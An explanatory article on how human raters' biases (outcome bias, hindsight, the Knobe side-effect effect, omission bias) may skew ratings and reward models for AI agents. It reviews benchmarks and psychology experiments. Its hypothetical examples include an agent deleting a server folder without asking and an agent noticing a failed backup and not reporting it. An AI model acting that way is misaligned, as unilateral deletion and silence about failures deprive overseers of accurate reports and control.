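# How Everyday Habits of Blame and Praise Skew Human Ratings of AI Agents

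## What raters are asked to judge, and where moral judgment enters

An AI agent is a language model that can act. It clicks through web pages, runs commands and edits files until it finishes a task or stops without finishing. Organizations that build and study agents often ask people, called raters, to score or compare how agents behave. The ratings may go into a published ranking or be used to train another agent to behave better.

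People who judge conduct tend to respond to more than the conduct itself, including how things happened to turn out, whether a side effect did harm or good, and whether harm came from doing something or letting it happen. Psychologists found these habits by studying how people judge other people. If raters judge AI agents the same way, these habits can affect the scores and, through training, how the agents behave.

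### How raters score and compare

A rater usually works from a run, the full record of what an agent saw and did on one task (technical papers call it a trajectory). In the simplest arrangement, the rater judges one run at a time. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labeled 1,302 runs by agents working on websites. For each run, an expert read the goal, the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning, then judged whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating actions. Each question had a yes-or-no answer. The benchmarks that supplied the tasks had automatic rules for checking success, but those rules recognized only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. This is a large part of the reason for using human raters.

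Other projects ask raters for more. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected pass-or-fail verdicts on 1,019 runs. For the successful runs, it also collected one score for how well the actions matched the intent of the task and another for how few steps the agent wasted. Annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) marked which subgoal each step pursued, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A single task took them 5 to 20 hours. Raters do much less work when they click a thumbs-up button or give a score from 1 to 5, two methods Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with human ratings.

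The alternative is to show raters two attempts at the same task and ask which is better. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 6,858 such votes from a public site where a user describes a website, two hidden agents each build it, and the user picks a winner. It included only votes from users who had spent between one and ten minutes trying the results. In *GDPval* (2025), a test using tasks from real occupations, experts from the relevant occupation ranked unlabeled pieces of finished work, taking over an hour per comparison on average. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a design for comparing computer-using agents in which the judge gets the task, replays of both runs and both final results, but not the agents' names. The judge can pick a side, declare a tie, reject both as unacceptable, or abstain.

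What raters can judge depends on what they are shown. Raters who see only the finished product can judge little except the result. When they get a replay along with the result, they see the decision and its outcome together and have to separate the two without help.

### What happens to the ratings

In testing, ratings are used to measure how well agents perform. An arena turns thousands of votes into a ranking of agents. Expert labels also serve as an answer key for model judges, the language models that stand in for human raters because human rating is slow and expensive. Lù and colleagues and Sun and colleagues collected their labels for this purpose. Any habit the experts share therefore becomes part of the standard that model judges are checked against.

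For much of what people want from an agent, nobody can write a formula that gives good behavior a high number. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, which is to estimate the formula from human feedback. Developers gather preference data, which are records of which of two responses or runs a rater judged better. They alter a language model so that it outputs a single number, then adjust it until the behavior that raters preferred tends to get the higher number. This is called a reward model. The agent then makes new attempts at tasks, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

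Chi and colleagues trained a reward model on 20,160 earlier votes from the same site, and their best version picked the human favorite in 70.2% of newer votes. They also used a reward model to train a website-building model, which improved its win rate against the starting version by 6.7 percentage points.

A vote in such a dataset records which attempt won, but not why. If raters marked an agent down for bad luck, the reward model can distinguish that from marking it down for bad judgment only through patterns in the other votes. Lambert warns that biases in preference data, such as a liking for flattery or long answers, pass easily to the final model. Some companies train on the preferences they collect from users, while others use them only for evaluation.

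In Lambert's account, learning from preferences is now one part of the training that turns a raw language model into a product, alongside training on tasks whose answers a program can check. AI-generated preferences have replaced some of the human ones, though the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage and do not publish the proportions. A skew in human ratings would therefore be somewhat diluted in a modern agent, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

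### One case, many judgments

Suppose a user tells an agent to free space on a company's server. The agent finds a large folder that nobody has opened for over a year. No program refers to it, and its name suggests a temporary export. The agent deletes the folder and reports how much space it has freed. A rater reads a record of the run and scores the agent's behavior from 1 to 5.

It can be unclear what a rating of 2 means, and psychologists have had the same trouble with their own questionnaires. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, lists studies in which researchers asked how bad an act was, whether it was wrong, whether it was permissible, how much blame someone deserved or how immoral the person was, and called all of these moral judgment. Malle argues that the term covers several distinct judgments, which draw on different information.

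People mostly call an action wrong when it was done on purpose. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" in contemporary American English, Malle found only one that arguably referred to something unintentional. A rater judging wrongness asks whether the agent knowingly broke a rule, such as one against deleting data without permission. *Moral judgment as information processing* summarizes the psychologist Fiery Cushman's account, in which judgments of wrongness depend on what the agent believed and wanted, while judgments of blame also depend on what it caused. Judgments of deserved punishment give weight to outcomes too, according to *Mental states*, a review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) of when intentions matter to moral judgment. A rater who knows that scores feed into training might well treat a low score as a punishment.

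Praise and blame work differently. Anderson (2020) suggests that praise is more a judgment of whether someone is a good person than of whether the action was good. Kupfer and colleagues add that people blame someone much less when a bad outcome was beyond that person's control, but do not reduce praise in the same way when a good outcome was equally accidental. Judgments of character can also differ from judgments of the act. In one study they cite, participants thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with the executive's own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, although they called neither request wrong.

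All of this rests on two questions that sound purely factual. The first is about intention, and asks whether the agent meant to destroy records or only to clear space. The second is about causation, and asks whether any loss to the company was caused by the deletion or by the employee who kept the only copy in a temporary folder.

The quality of the decision is a separate matter. The rater judges whether deleting the folder was a good bet, given what the agent could know, compared with asking the user or archiving the folder first. A rater can answer that without using moral terms.

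Lù and colleagues asked their experts three questions, none of which mentions blame. Raters who simply vote for the better of two runs are given almost no criteria, so each decides privately what "better" means. That leaves room for moral judgment, but few experiments have directly tested how much of it enters people's ratings of modern agents.

### Three changes to the case

The same deletion can turn out differently. Nobody may ever miss the folder, or an accountant may need it the next morning when no copy exists. If raters judge the decision to delete it differently depending on which of these happens, that difference is an outcome effect. Philosophers discuss such cases as moral luck. Psychologists study a closely related effect, hindsight bias, which is the tendency to see the accountant's need as more predictable after learning of it.

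Now suppose the agent notes in its reasoning that the clean-up will affect another team on the same server, and goes ahead because its task is to free space. In one version, the clean-up slows that team's work, and in the other, it speeds that work up. The side-effect effect, or Knobe effect, is people's tendency to say more readily that an agent caused a side effect intentionally when it is harmful than when it is helpful.

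Finally, suppose the company loses some files because a nightly backup failed. The agent either caused the failure with its clean-up or noticed the failure and didn't report it. A rater with omission bias judges the agent more harshly for causing the failure than for not reporting it, even though the company loses the same files either way.

### When a difference is a distortion

Whether raters are right to give the two sequels different scores depends on what the rating is meant to measure. A score for the result should drop when the accountant needs the folder, because the company is worse off. A score for the decision should stay the same, because the agent had the same information and did the same thing in both cases. A rating of character is a judgment about how the agent is likely to behave elsewhere, and an agent that deletes without asking has shown that tendency whether or not anyone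 needed the folder. For testing and training, the skew that matters is a systematic gap between the ratings people give and the quality those ratings are meant to measure.

Some rating protocols already make this distinction. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to fail any run whose answer the agent had not obtained or verified through its environment, even if the answer happened to be correct. This rule denies credit for luck, and by the same logic, an agent that deleted the folder without checking anything would fail even if nobody missed it. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), annotators judged whole runs and single steps separately. A run succeeded if the computer ended in the state the user had asked for, without harmful changes that someone would have to repair. A step was correct if it raised the chance of success. The annotators marked bad steps inside successful runs and good steps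 inside failed ones, and the paper treats the two kinds of label as independent.

This distinction is harder to apply in practice than in theory. Wang and colleagues give the example of a step that adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug. They think a judge could reasonably say that the agent made progress or that it didn't, depending on what the judge attends to.

A bad outcome can also be evidence about the quality of the decision. If the record does not show how carefully the agent checked the folder, then learning that the accountant needed it makes carelessness more likely, and a rater who lowers the decision score is reasoning sensibly. Kupfer and colleagues describe people inferring negligence from harm in this way. But this justification weakens as the record becomes more complete, because a rater who can read every check the agent ran learns very little about those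 checks from the outcome.

In both versions of the shared server case, the agent had the same aim, so a rater asked about its aims should give the same answer for both. A rater asked about its character could reasonably judge the two versions differently, because going ahead despite a foreseen harm suggests indifference, while going ahead with a foreseen benefit is little evidence of character. Some of the asymmetry may also come from the instructions. The annotators for *CUARewardBench* had to look for harmful side effects but had no matching criterion for helpful ones. In the backup case, a company might deliberately want agents that are more reluctant to break things than to stay silent. Harsher scores for breaking the backup would then carry out that policy, but they would be a skew if the company only wanted to measure its losses.

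### Why agreement can hide the skew

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that annotation teams consistently treat agreement between raters as their main measure of quality. Lù and colleagues cite 89.3% agreement on success as a sign of consistency. Wang and colleagues report values between 0.847 and 0.987 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly.

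Such figures measure random differences between raters, but they cannot detect a bias that all the raters share. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, point out that annotators can be perfectly reliable while sharing a systematic bias. If they all code "student engagement" as raising a hand, they will agree closely but miss every quiet student who is paying attention. The paper is about educational data, but its argument does not depend on that setting. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) adds that biased guidelines can produce high agreement.

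*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one model judge with two panels of human raters who had scored the same items. Each panel was internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, but the judge's scores correlated strongly with one panel's and not with the other's. This shows that two groups of raters can each pass the standard check of internal consistency while measuring different things. The comparison covers a single dataset and does not identify the cause of the split, so it is not evidence about blame or luck in particular.

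Suppose three raters read the folder run, all learn about the accountant, and all give the decision a 2. More raters with the same habit would only make the average look more precise. Procedures for settling disputes would not help either, because the raters agree. Sun and colleagues, for example, send split verdicts to two senior reviewers but treat unanimous ones as final. The risk is probably smaller for their pass-or-fail question, which has a strict written standard, than for an open request to rate how well an agent behaved. To detect such a shared habit, someone has to keep the run the same, change only the ending, and see whether the scores change.

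## Experiments on outcomes: the same decision blamed more when it ends badly

### Judging a decision when the odds are known

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, changed only the endings of stories about people's decisions. They gave 20 undergraduates a list of 15 medical decisions, along with the odds that the decision-maker knew. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to operate, and the operation succeeds. The same case appeared elsewhere in the list, as far away as possible, with a last line in which the man died.

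The students rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The instructions asked them to evaluate the decision itself and the quality of the thinking behind it. On average, they gave the physician's decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed. Across all the matched pairs, decisions were rated an average of 0.70 points higher when they succeeded than when they failed.

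In another case, a physician had to choose between two diagnostic tests that were equally good according to the numbers provided. The chosen test pointed to a disease for which treatment works one time in three. Students rated the choice of test at −0.22 when the treatment worked and −1.35 when it failed, although failure was always the more likely result. In a pair of cases about ordering a worthless test, however, the outcome made no real difference (1.15 after success, 1.20 after failure). Students also gave identical ratings in 46% of the pairs, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design may have understated the effect.

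Baron and Hershey stated the odds to separate this effect from hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had told people how a story ended and asked how likely that ending would have seemed to someone who didn't know it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who hadn't been told the ending. If the bypass case had left out the 8% risk of death, readers who learned that the patient died might have estimated a higher risk and rated the decision lower for that reason. Because the case stated the risk, the outcome seems to have affected the ratings directly. Baron and Hershey suggest that people overextend a useful rule of thumb, that bad results tend to come from bad decisions. They also suggest that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. Participants who were asked thought outcomes should not count, but outcomes still affected their ratings.

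Twenty students is a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 692 people in 2023, after registering their plan in advance (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). This time different participants saw different endings, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Ratings were again higher after success, and FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as successful.

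### Why punishment follows the result

Rating the thinking behind a decision is a fairly unemotional task. In experiments on moral judgment, participants instead rate wrongness, blame and punishment, and the outcome affects these ratings to different degrees.

The best-known demonstration is a set of stories that Cushman published in 2008. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) describes one of them. Jenny welds a piece of metal in a sculpture class. In one version she burns her partner's hand, and in another she doesn't. When Jenny meant no harm, participants who read about the burn assigned her substantially more blame and punishment, but did not judge her action more wrong. These results support Cushman's account, in which what a person caused affects blame and punishment much more than judgments of wrongness.

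There are practical reasons to base punishment on outcomes. Nobes and colleagues suggest that punishing a harmful result, even an accidental one, signals that it must not happen again. People needn't be thinking about deterrence, since an impulse to retaliate after harm would have the same effect. Baron and Hershey add that people deciding on a punishment seldom know exactly what the other person knew, and that serious damage is some clue to negligence. Punishing by outcome is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but it becomes a problem when someone asks for a rating of a decision and the rater gives something closer to a punishment.

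The results of later experiments match Cushman's for punishment but mostly differ for blame, which they place closer to wrongness. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Cushman asked how much blame the person deserved, while the later studies asked how blameworthy the person was for a particular action. Nobes and colleagues think participants may have taken Cushman's question to be about blame for the harm. A reckless driver who hits nobody is blameworthy for driving recklessly but has caused no harm to be blamed for.

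### One ending or both

Philosophers have treated outcome effects as a deep problem, which they call moral luck. Two people drive home equally drunk. A child stumbles in front of one car and dies, while the other driver gets home safely. Many philosophers assume that most of us blame the first driver more. Yet most of us also accept that people are responsible only for what they control, and neither driver controlled where the child was. If people firmly hold both views, ordinary morality contradicts itself.

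Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, point out that this puzzle is about people who consider both drivers, whereas most experiments had shown each participant only one ending. They tested both designs with a story about a mother who is running a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. In one version, the mother, Anna, returns to find her son drowned, and in the other, Beth finds hers standing where she left him. One group of 196 people read about either Anna or Beth. Another group of 95 read about both and rated each mother in turn.

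The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The last column comes from the group that read both stories.

| Judgment | Effect of the ending when each person read one story | Effect when each person read both | Share who rated the two mothers the same |
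|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

When people read both stories, nearly nine in ten judged the mothers equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong. The small average effects that remained came from a minority. But more than a third of participants still gave the two mothers different punishments. Kneer and Machery found a similar pattern with a toymaker who uses an untested paint that may contain lead. Of the 320 people who read both endings, 83% assigned equal blame but only 55% assigned equal punishment. Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophers' puzzle mostly disappears, because few people have the intuition that creates it.

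Participants always read the bad ending first, and each question named both mothers, which could have led them to think they should treat the two alike. But pressure to be consistent should have evened out the punishment ratings too, and it didn't. In a separate study, Kneer and Machery asked 121 people about the general principle without showing them a story first. About three quarters agreed that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally blameworthy, whatever happens next by chance.

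Baron and Hershey's students also saw both endings, but the outcome still swayed their judgments. The endings were scattered through a list of other cases, so the students rarely saw a matching pair together. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but it seems likely that seeing both endings together reduces the outcome's influence much more than seeing them at separate points.

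### From a flood to blame, step by step

Kneer and Machery's separate groups did blame Anna more than Beth. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) used an experiment with 169 people to trace the steps that produce such a difference.

Ms. Russel grows strawberries and houses her workers near a river during the harvest. The river flooded two years ago. She paid for flood protection in previous years, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on new kitchens for the workers. Half the participants read that the river stayed low all season and the workers enjoyed their kitchens. The other half read that a downpour "nobody saw coming" flooded the lodgings in the night, killing a worker and his two children.

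Everyone then answered the same questions. They first rated how likely a flood had been, from an objective point of view, on a scale from 0 to 100. Next, they rated to what extent Ms. Russel had good reasons to believe that there would be no flood, which Kneer and Skoczeń used to measure how likely the flood should have looked from her position. They then rated recklessness (whether she was aware of a substantial risk), negligence (whether she should have been aware of one), blame and deserved punishment.

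People who read about the flood thought it had been more likely (*d* = 0.66) and that her reasons for expecting a dry year were weaker (0.78). They agreed more strongly that she should have been aware of the risk (0.61). They blamed her more (0.70), by between 0.7 and 1.8 points on a seven-point scale.

Kneer and Skoczeń used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of the difference between two groups is due to an intermediate factor. The flood raised negligence ratings only indirectly, by changing what participants thought Ms. Russel had reason to expect. Participants who thought she had less reason to feel safe rated her more negligent and so blamed her more. Their view of her reasons also affected blame independently of negligence. After accounting for both judgments, Kneer and Skoczeń found no reliable effect of the flood itself on blame.

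So the participants seem to have reasoned quite sensibly from a bad premise. If a flood had looked likely, ignoring it would have been negligent and would have deserved blame. The error, if it is one, is hindsight bias in their estimate of what she could have expected, even though they had read that nobody saw the downpour coming.

A well-known weakness of mediation analysis is that researchers measure the steps in between without controlling them. Here the questions also came in a fixed order, from probability through negligence to blame, which might have led participants to reason in that order. Kneer and Machery's work makes the question order less worrying. In an experiment with 566 people, they asked the moral question about the mother first and the questions about probability and negligence afterwards, and negligence still accounted for part of the effect. Participants put the chance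 of an accident at 59% after reading about the drowning and 47% after reading the harmless version. They thought that Anna should have known more about the danger than Beth did, but not that she actually knew more.

Punishment again differed from the other measures. In the flood experiment, the outcome had its largest effect on punishment (1.18), and only about a third of that effect was explained by judgments of probability and negligence. The rest appeared to be a direct response to the deaths.

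Kneer and Skoczeń also showed both endings to a separate group of 84 people. More than 60% of them blamed the two farmers equally, but the average effect on blame fell only from 0.70 to 0.49, a less clear-cut result than the one for the two mothers. Comparing the endings clearly reduces the effect, but does not always bring it close to zero.

### What is left once negligence is measured

If outcomes affect blame mainly by changing how negligent a person seems, then much of the older research may have unintentionally measured judgments of negligence. The stories it used typically report an accident without saying how careful the person was. *They Should Have Known Better* (Nobes and Martin, 2022) varied this information. In its story, a driver steers through a big pile of leaves at her brother's request. Under the leaves are either some large sticks or two children, whom the car kills. Different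 versions described the driver as careful, negligent or reckless, or did not say how careful she was.

In the first of two experiments, with 343 people, the ending affected blame only slightly, and how the story described the driver's care mattered far more. Participants blamed her about one point more on an 11-point scale when the children died, and their judgments of how negligent and how causally responsible she was accounted for nearly all of that difference.

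Both negligence and harm made punishment more likely. When the driver was negligent or reckless and the children died, 80% of participants sentenced her to at least a few weeks in jail. That fell to 34% when she was careful and the children died, and to under 5% when she was negligent or reckless but only broke some sticks. A second experiment with 341 people found the same pattern.

Participants who read nothing about the driver's care rated her about as negligent as did those who read that she had been negligent. When an account leaves out precautions, people seem to assume there weren't any.

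Nobes and colleagues then used an older story about a man called Garmess, who hears noises upstairs in his house and confronts a stranger. In their second experiment, with 241 people, the stranger was either a burglar who fled unharmed or a family friend who died. Garmess had a gun, a baseball bat or no weapon. The outcome had a slight direct effect on blame. With perceived negligence, causation and intention held constant, each extra point of severity on an 11-point scale added about 0.09 points of blame, 0.11 of wrongness and 0.28 of punishment. An extra point of perceived negligence added 0.60 points of blame. When Garmess was unarmed and only called out, startling the man into a fall, Nobes and colleagues found no effect of the outcome on any of the three judgments. But only about 80 people read those versions, and Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis had earlier found a small effect using a similar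 story.

Mazzocco and colleagues also suggest the reverse order, in which a terrible result makes people want to blame someone, and they then describe the person as negligent to justify it. Nobes and colleagues reply that changing the weapon changed both perceived negligence and blame, so negligence must be more than an excuse. This shows that perceived negligence can affect blame, but not which of the two changes first when only the outcome differs, and Nobes and colleagues accept that the influence may run both ways. Kneer and Skoczeń found that an expert's statement of the odds weakens the effect, which fits better with the explanation based on perceived probability.

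These effects are not always large. Nobes and colleagues cite a 2000 meta-analysis by Robbennolt in which the average correlation between outcome severity and blame was 0.17. Dramatic contrasts, such as dead children versus broken sticks, probably produce bigger effects than most real cases would.

### When a bad result is evidence

Some simple numbers show how strongly a bad outcome can point to carelessness when nobody saw the work. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it is careful it fails on 1% of tasks, and if it is careless it fails on 10%. Imagine 1,000 tasks done carefully and 1,000 done carelessly. The careful work produces 10 failures and the careless work produces 100, so 100 of the 110 failures come from carelessness. In symbols:

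P(careless | failure) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

One failure therefore raises the chance that the agent was careless from 50% to about 91%, while one success lowers it only to about 48%. Someone who sees only results is right to react much more strongly to a single failure than to a single success.

If a full record of the work shows that the agent was careful, the chance of carelessness is zero both before and after the failure, which was simply one of the 1% of careful attempts that go wrong. Records are seldom that conclusive. If there is still a 1% chance that the agent was careless in some way the record doesn't show, a failure raises that chance to about 9%. A rater may reasonably respond to that increase by looking again for a missed step, but the agent was still very probably careful. A rater who becomes almost certain of carelessness is treating the failure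 as if there were no record.

Baron and Hershey likewise hold that outcomes are fair evidence only about things the decision-maker knew and the judge does not. In their comparison, you learn something about how many red cards an unfamiliar deck holds by drawing from it, but you learn nothing new by drawing from an ordinary deck and putting the card back each time.

It is harder to say which kind of reasoning the participants used. Nobes and colleagues favor the generous reading. In their view, participants told that the man upstairs was a burglar may never consider that he could have been innocent, but those told he was a family friend have to, and may then notice that Garmess could have shouted a warning first. Nobes and colleagues call this re-evaluation with the benefit of hindsight and think it reasonable.

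Kneer and Skoczeń tried to test whether people really believe that an outcome should change the estimated odds. If people do, they argued, they should still rate the flood as more likely for the unlucky farmer when they see both farmers together. About 80% of participants gave the two farmers probabilities within five points of each other. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that, by the participants' own standards, the judgments people make when they see only one farmer are distorted.

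The equal ratings in this side-by-side test don't help decide between the two theories, because both predict them. Someone who treats outcomes as evidence should also give both farmers the same probability, since the two stories describe the same risk and the reader has now seen both results. Nobes and colleagues make the related point that showing both endings draws everyone's attention to the overlooked possibility.

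The bypass case is better evidence of a real bias because the students were told the odds. They might still have assumed that the physician knew something more about this particular patient. If so, the outcome should affect ratings more when a physician decides than when patients decide for themselves. It did in the heart cases, where failure lowered the physician's rating by 0.90 of a point and the patient's by 0.25. In parallel cases about liver surgery, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.75 and 0.70. A study of 20 students can't settle much, but guesses about private medical knowledge don't seem to be the whole explanation.

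Outcomes can also make ratings unreliable as a measurement even when the raters are rational. Suppose a rater learns something true from a bad ending, such as that it would have been wiser to ask before deleting an old folder. Asking would have been equally wise in the run where nobody missed the folder, but the rater of that run doesn't learn this. Both raters may have reasoned well from what they read, but they gave the same decision different scores, so at least one score is wrong.

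### Scoring one finished run at a time

A rater who scores completed runs one by one is like the participants who read a single ending. When the rater scores the agent's decision to delete the folder that an accountant turned out to need, the rater already knows about the loss. A folder that nobody had opened for a year may now look like an obvious risk, and the agent may look like one that should have asked. The rater has no copy of the run in which the accountant never called, so nothing in the task would show that knowing the outcome may have affected the score.

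Scoring many runs in one sitting probably doesn't fix the problem, since different runs contain different decisions. Asking raters to choose between two runs looks more promising, but Kneer and Machery used two stories that were identical up to the ending. Two attempts by different agents usually differ in both decisions and results, so a rater can prefer the luckier attempt without noticing that luck was involved.

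The question raters are asked should also affect how much luck skews their ratings. If the experiments on people are a guide, luck would skew ratings most when raters are asked what penalty an agent deserves, and less when they are asked whether a particular action was wrong. Asking about the quality of the decision would not necessarily remove the bias, since Baron and Hershey asked about that and still found it.

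It is uncertain how large the effect would be for AI agents. In most of these experiments, members of the public read short stories about people, often ending in a death. A trained rater applying a strict written standard to a long record of a mildly annoying failure might be affected much less. If the effect carried over at a *d* of 0.4, and raters' scores on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of about one point, bad luck would lower an agent's score by about 0.4 points on average.

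A detailed record will help only if it includes the agent's precautions. Nobes and Martin's participants assumed negligence when the story included no information about care. Raters could make the same assumption about an agent that checks a folder thoroughly but doesn't record the checks, and they would be most likely to do so when the run ends badly.

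## Experiments on side effects: harm is called intentional, help is not

### A chairman who doesn't care

Experiments on side effects use a decision-maker who knows how things will turn out, unlike the people in the stories used in the experiments on outcomes. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the harm and only wants the profit. The company starts the program, and the environment is harmed as expected. In the other story, the program helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent to the help.

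Knobe asked people how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and whether he had intentionally harmed or helped the environment. Eighty-two percent of those who read about the harm said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he had helped it intentionally.

This went against a conclusion that Knobe and Bertram Malle had published in 1997, that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. In both stories, the chairman was trying to make money and was indifferent to the environment.

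The result might have reflected what people think of corporations, so Knobe gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill. The lieutenant cares only about capturing the hill, but he knows that the move will take the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire in one version and out of it in the other. In the first version, 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire. In the second, 30% said he intentionally took them out of it.

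Knobe also found that participants blamed people for harm more than they praised them for help. Across the two experiments, they gave an average of 4.8 points of blame and 1.4 points of praise. Participants who assigned more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional. The correlation was fairly strong, at 0.53, but someone could still easily give one answer without the other.

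### How large the effect is, and for whom

Knobe's samples were small and drawn from people who happened to be in the park. The best current estimate comes from *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), which put a shortened chairman story into a German household survey with a random sample of the population. The analysis included 2,295 people. Of those who read about harm, 90.5% called it intentional, compared with 7.5% of those who read about help. Blame averaged 5.18 and praise 2.44 on a scale from 1 (none) to 6.

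Blame still exceeded praise among people who gave the same answer about intention. Among those who said the chairman acted intentionally, blame for the harm averaged 5.34 and praise for the help 3.90. Among those who said he didn't, blame averaged 3.70 and praise 2.32. So about half of the overall gap between blame and praise remains when the answers about intention match. This evidence is limited because two of the groups had only around 100 members, and people were grouped by their own answers rather than randomly assigned. Still, it suggests that removing a question about intention from a rating form would not be enough to even out the marks for harm and help.

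The effect varied somewhat among participants. First-generation immigrants were about 10 percentage points less likely than native Germans to call the harm intentional, and about 11 points more likely to call the help intentional. People in managerial jobs showed a stronger effect than others, so familiarity with executive decisions apparently did not reduce it. Women showed a slightly stronger effect than men, and personality had no detectable effect on judgments of intention.

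The statistical model predicts the weakest effect for men who are first-generation immigrants, belong to a religious community and have young children, with 71% calling the harm intentional and 43% the help. It predicts the strongest effect for native women in management with no religious affiliation, at 97% and 1%. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and they treat the results as leads for further research. The story people read affected their answers far more than any of their personal characteristics did.

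This habit is so widespread that it would look like good agreement between raters. Two people drawn at random from the German group that read about harm would give the same answer about 83% of the time, and two from the group that read about help would do so 86% of the time.

In *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals*, Hernández-Conde and Vicente (2025) compared 99 autistic adults with 99 non-autistic adults. They expected a larger effect in the autistic group because earlier research had suggested that autistic people have more difficulty separating goals from side effects. Besides the chairman story, participants read about a candidate whose campaign argument gives voters a right or wrong idea of the economy, and about a mayor whose modern street furniture makes the city prettier or uglier. Each participant saw either the good or the bad version of each story.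 Participants said whether the side effect was intentional and rated, from −3 to 3, whether the person "did the right thing".

| Side effect | Group | Bad effect called intentional | Good effect called intentional | Disapproved when effect was bad | Approved when effect was good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Autistic | 92% | 13% | 91% | 64% |
| Environment | Non-autistic | 82% | 12% | 94% | 61% |
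| Voters' beliefs | Autistic | 87% | 53% | 62% | 59% |
| Voters' beliefs | Non-autistic | 74% | 26% | 83% | 53% |
| City's looks | Autistic | 85% | 31% | 27% | 69% |
| City's looks | Non-autistic | 65% | 34% | 52% | 55% |

Both groups showed the asymmetry in all three stories. The differences between the groups are harder to interpret, because the autistic participants were native English speakers from an online recruitment site, while the others were mostly Spanish speakers at universities in Spain. In a separate check, 39 people confused side effects with means to an end in about a quarter of their answers. Some participants in experiments like these therefore probably misread the story.

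People judge groups the same way. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, replaced the chairman with a board. 97% of participants agreed that the board had intentionally harmed the environment, while 21% agreed that it had intentionally helped. A separate group answered only the question about blame or praise, so that question could not have influenced the answers about intention. Their ratings averaged 7.23 for blame and 3.45 for praise on a scale from 0 to 8. Even when participants read that every board member had personally opposed the program, 76% said that the board had intentionally done the harm.

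Michael and Szigeti then used a story about a fictitious corporation, ACME. This time 87% called the harm intentional and 44% called the help intentional, a much smaller gap. One possible reason is that nobody in the ACME story says they don't care, and the company just follows its business policies. Most AI agents don't say they don't care either, so the ACME figures may be a better guide to how people judge them than the chairman's figures, although experiments with robots test this more directly.

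### Foreseen harm and actual harm

In most of these stories, the decision-maker expects harm and the harm then happens, so either the expectation or the outcome could explain people's answers. Oda (2023) separated the two by giving 258 Japanese adults new versions of the lieutenant's story. Three groups read that the lieutenant sends ten soldiers into the line of fire, expecting some to die. In one group's version none are killed, in another's five are, and in the third's all ten are. A fourth group read the version in which the order takes the squad out of danger.

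On a scale from 0 to 8, the median rating of intentionality was 7 when nobody died and 8 when five or ten died, with no reliable difference among the three. It was 5 for the rescue. The median rating of blame did rise, from 6 when nobody died to 7 when five died, but it was no higher when all ten died.

If this pattern holds when people rate AI agents, both effects could appear in the ratings of a single run. Raters would judge whether the agent meant a harm mostly by what it knowingly risked, but how much they blamed it would also depend on what happened next.

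### Why the answers differ

Knobe at first suggested that people call harm intentional more readily than help because they are readier to blame than to praise. After four more experiments, Knobe (2003) argued in *Intentional action in folk psychology* that judgments of good and bad are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. On this view, people who say that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment are using the word correctly, because "intentionally" describes more than what someone was aiming at. Hernández-Conde and Vicente note that the asymmetry persists when researchers replace "intend" with words such as "decide" or "oppose".

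Cova, Lantian and Boudesseul (2016) provide some of the best support for this view in *Can the Knobe Effect Be Explained Away?* They found that participants' moral evaluations still explained part of the effect after accounting for a range of non-moral factors. But their evidence comes from a mediation analysis, like the one in the flood experiment, and has the same difficulty in showing what causes what.

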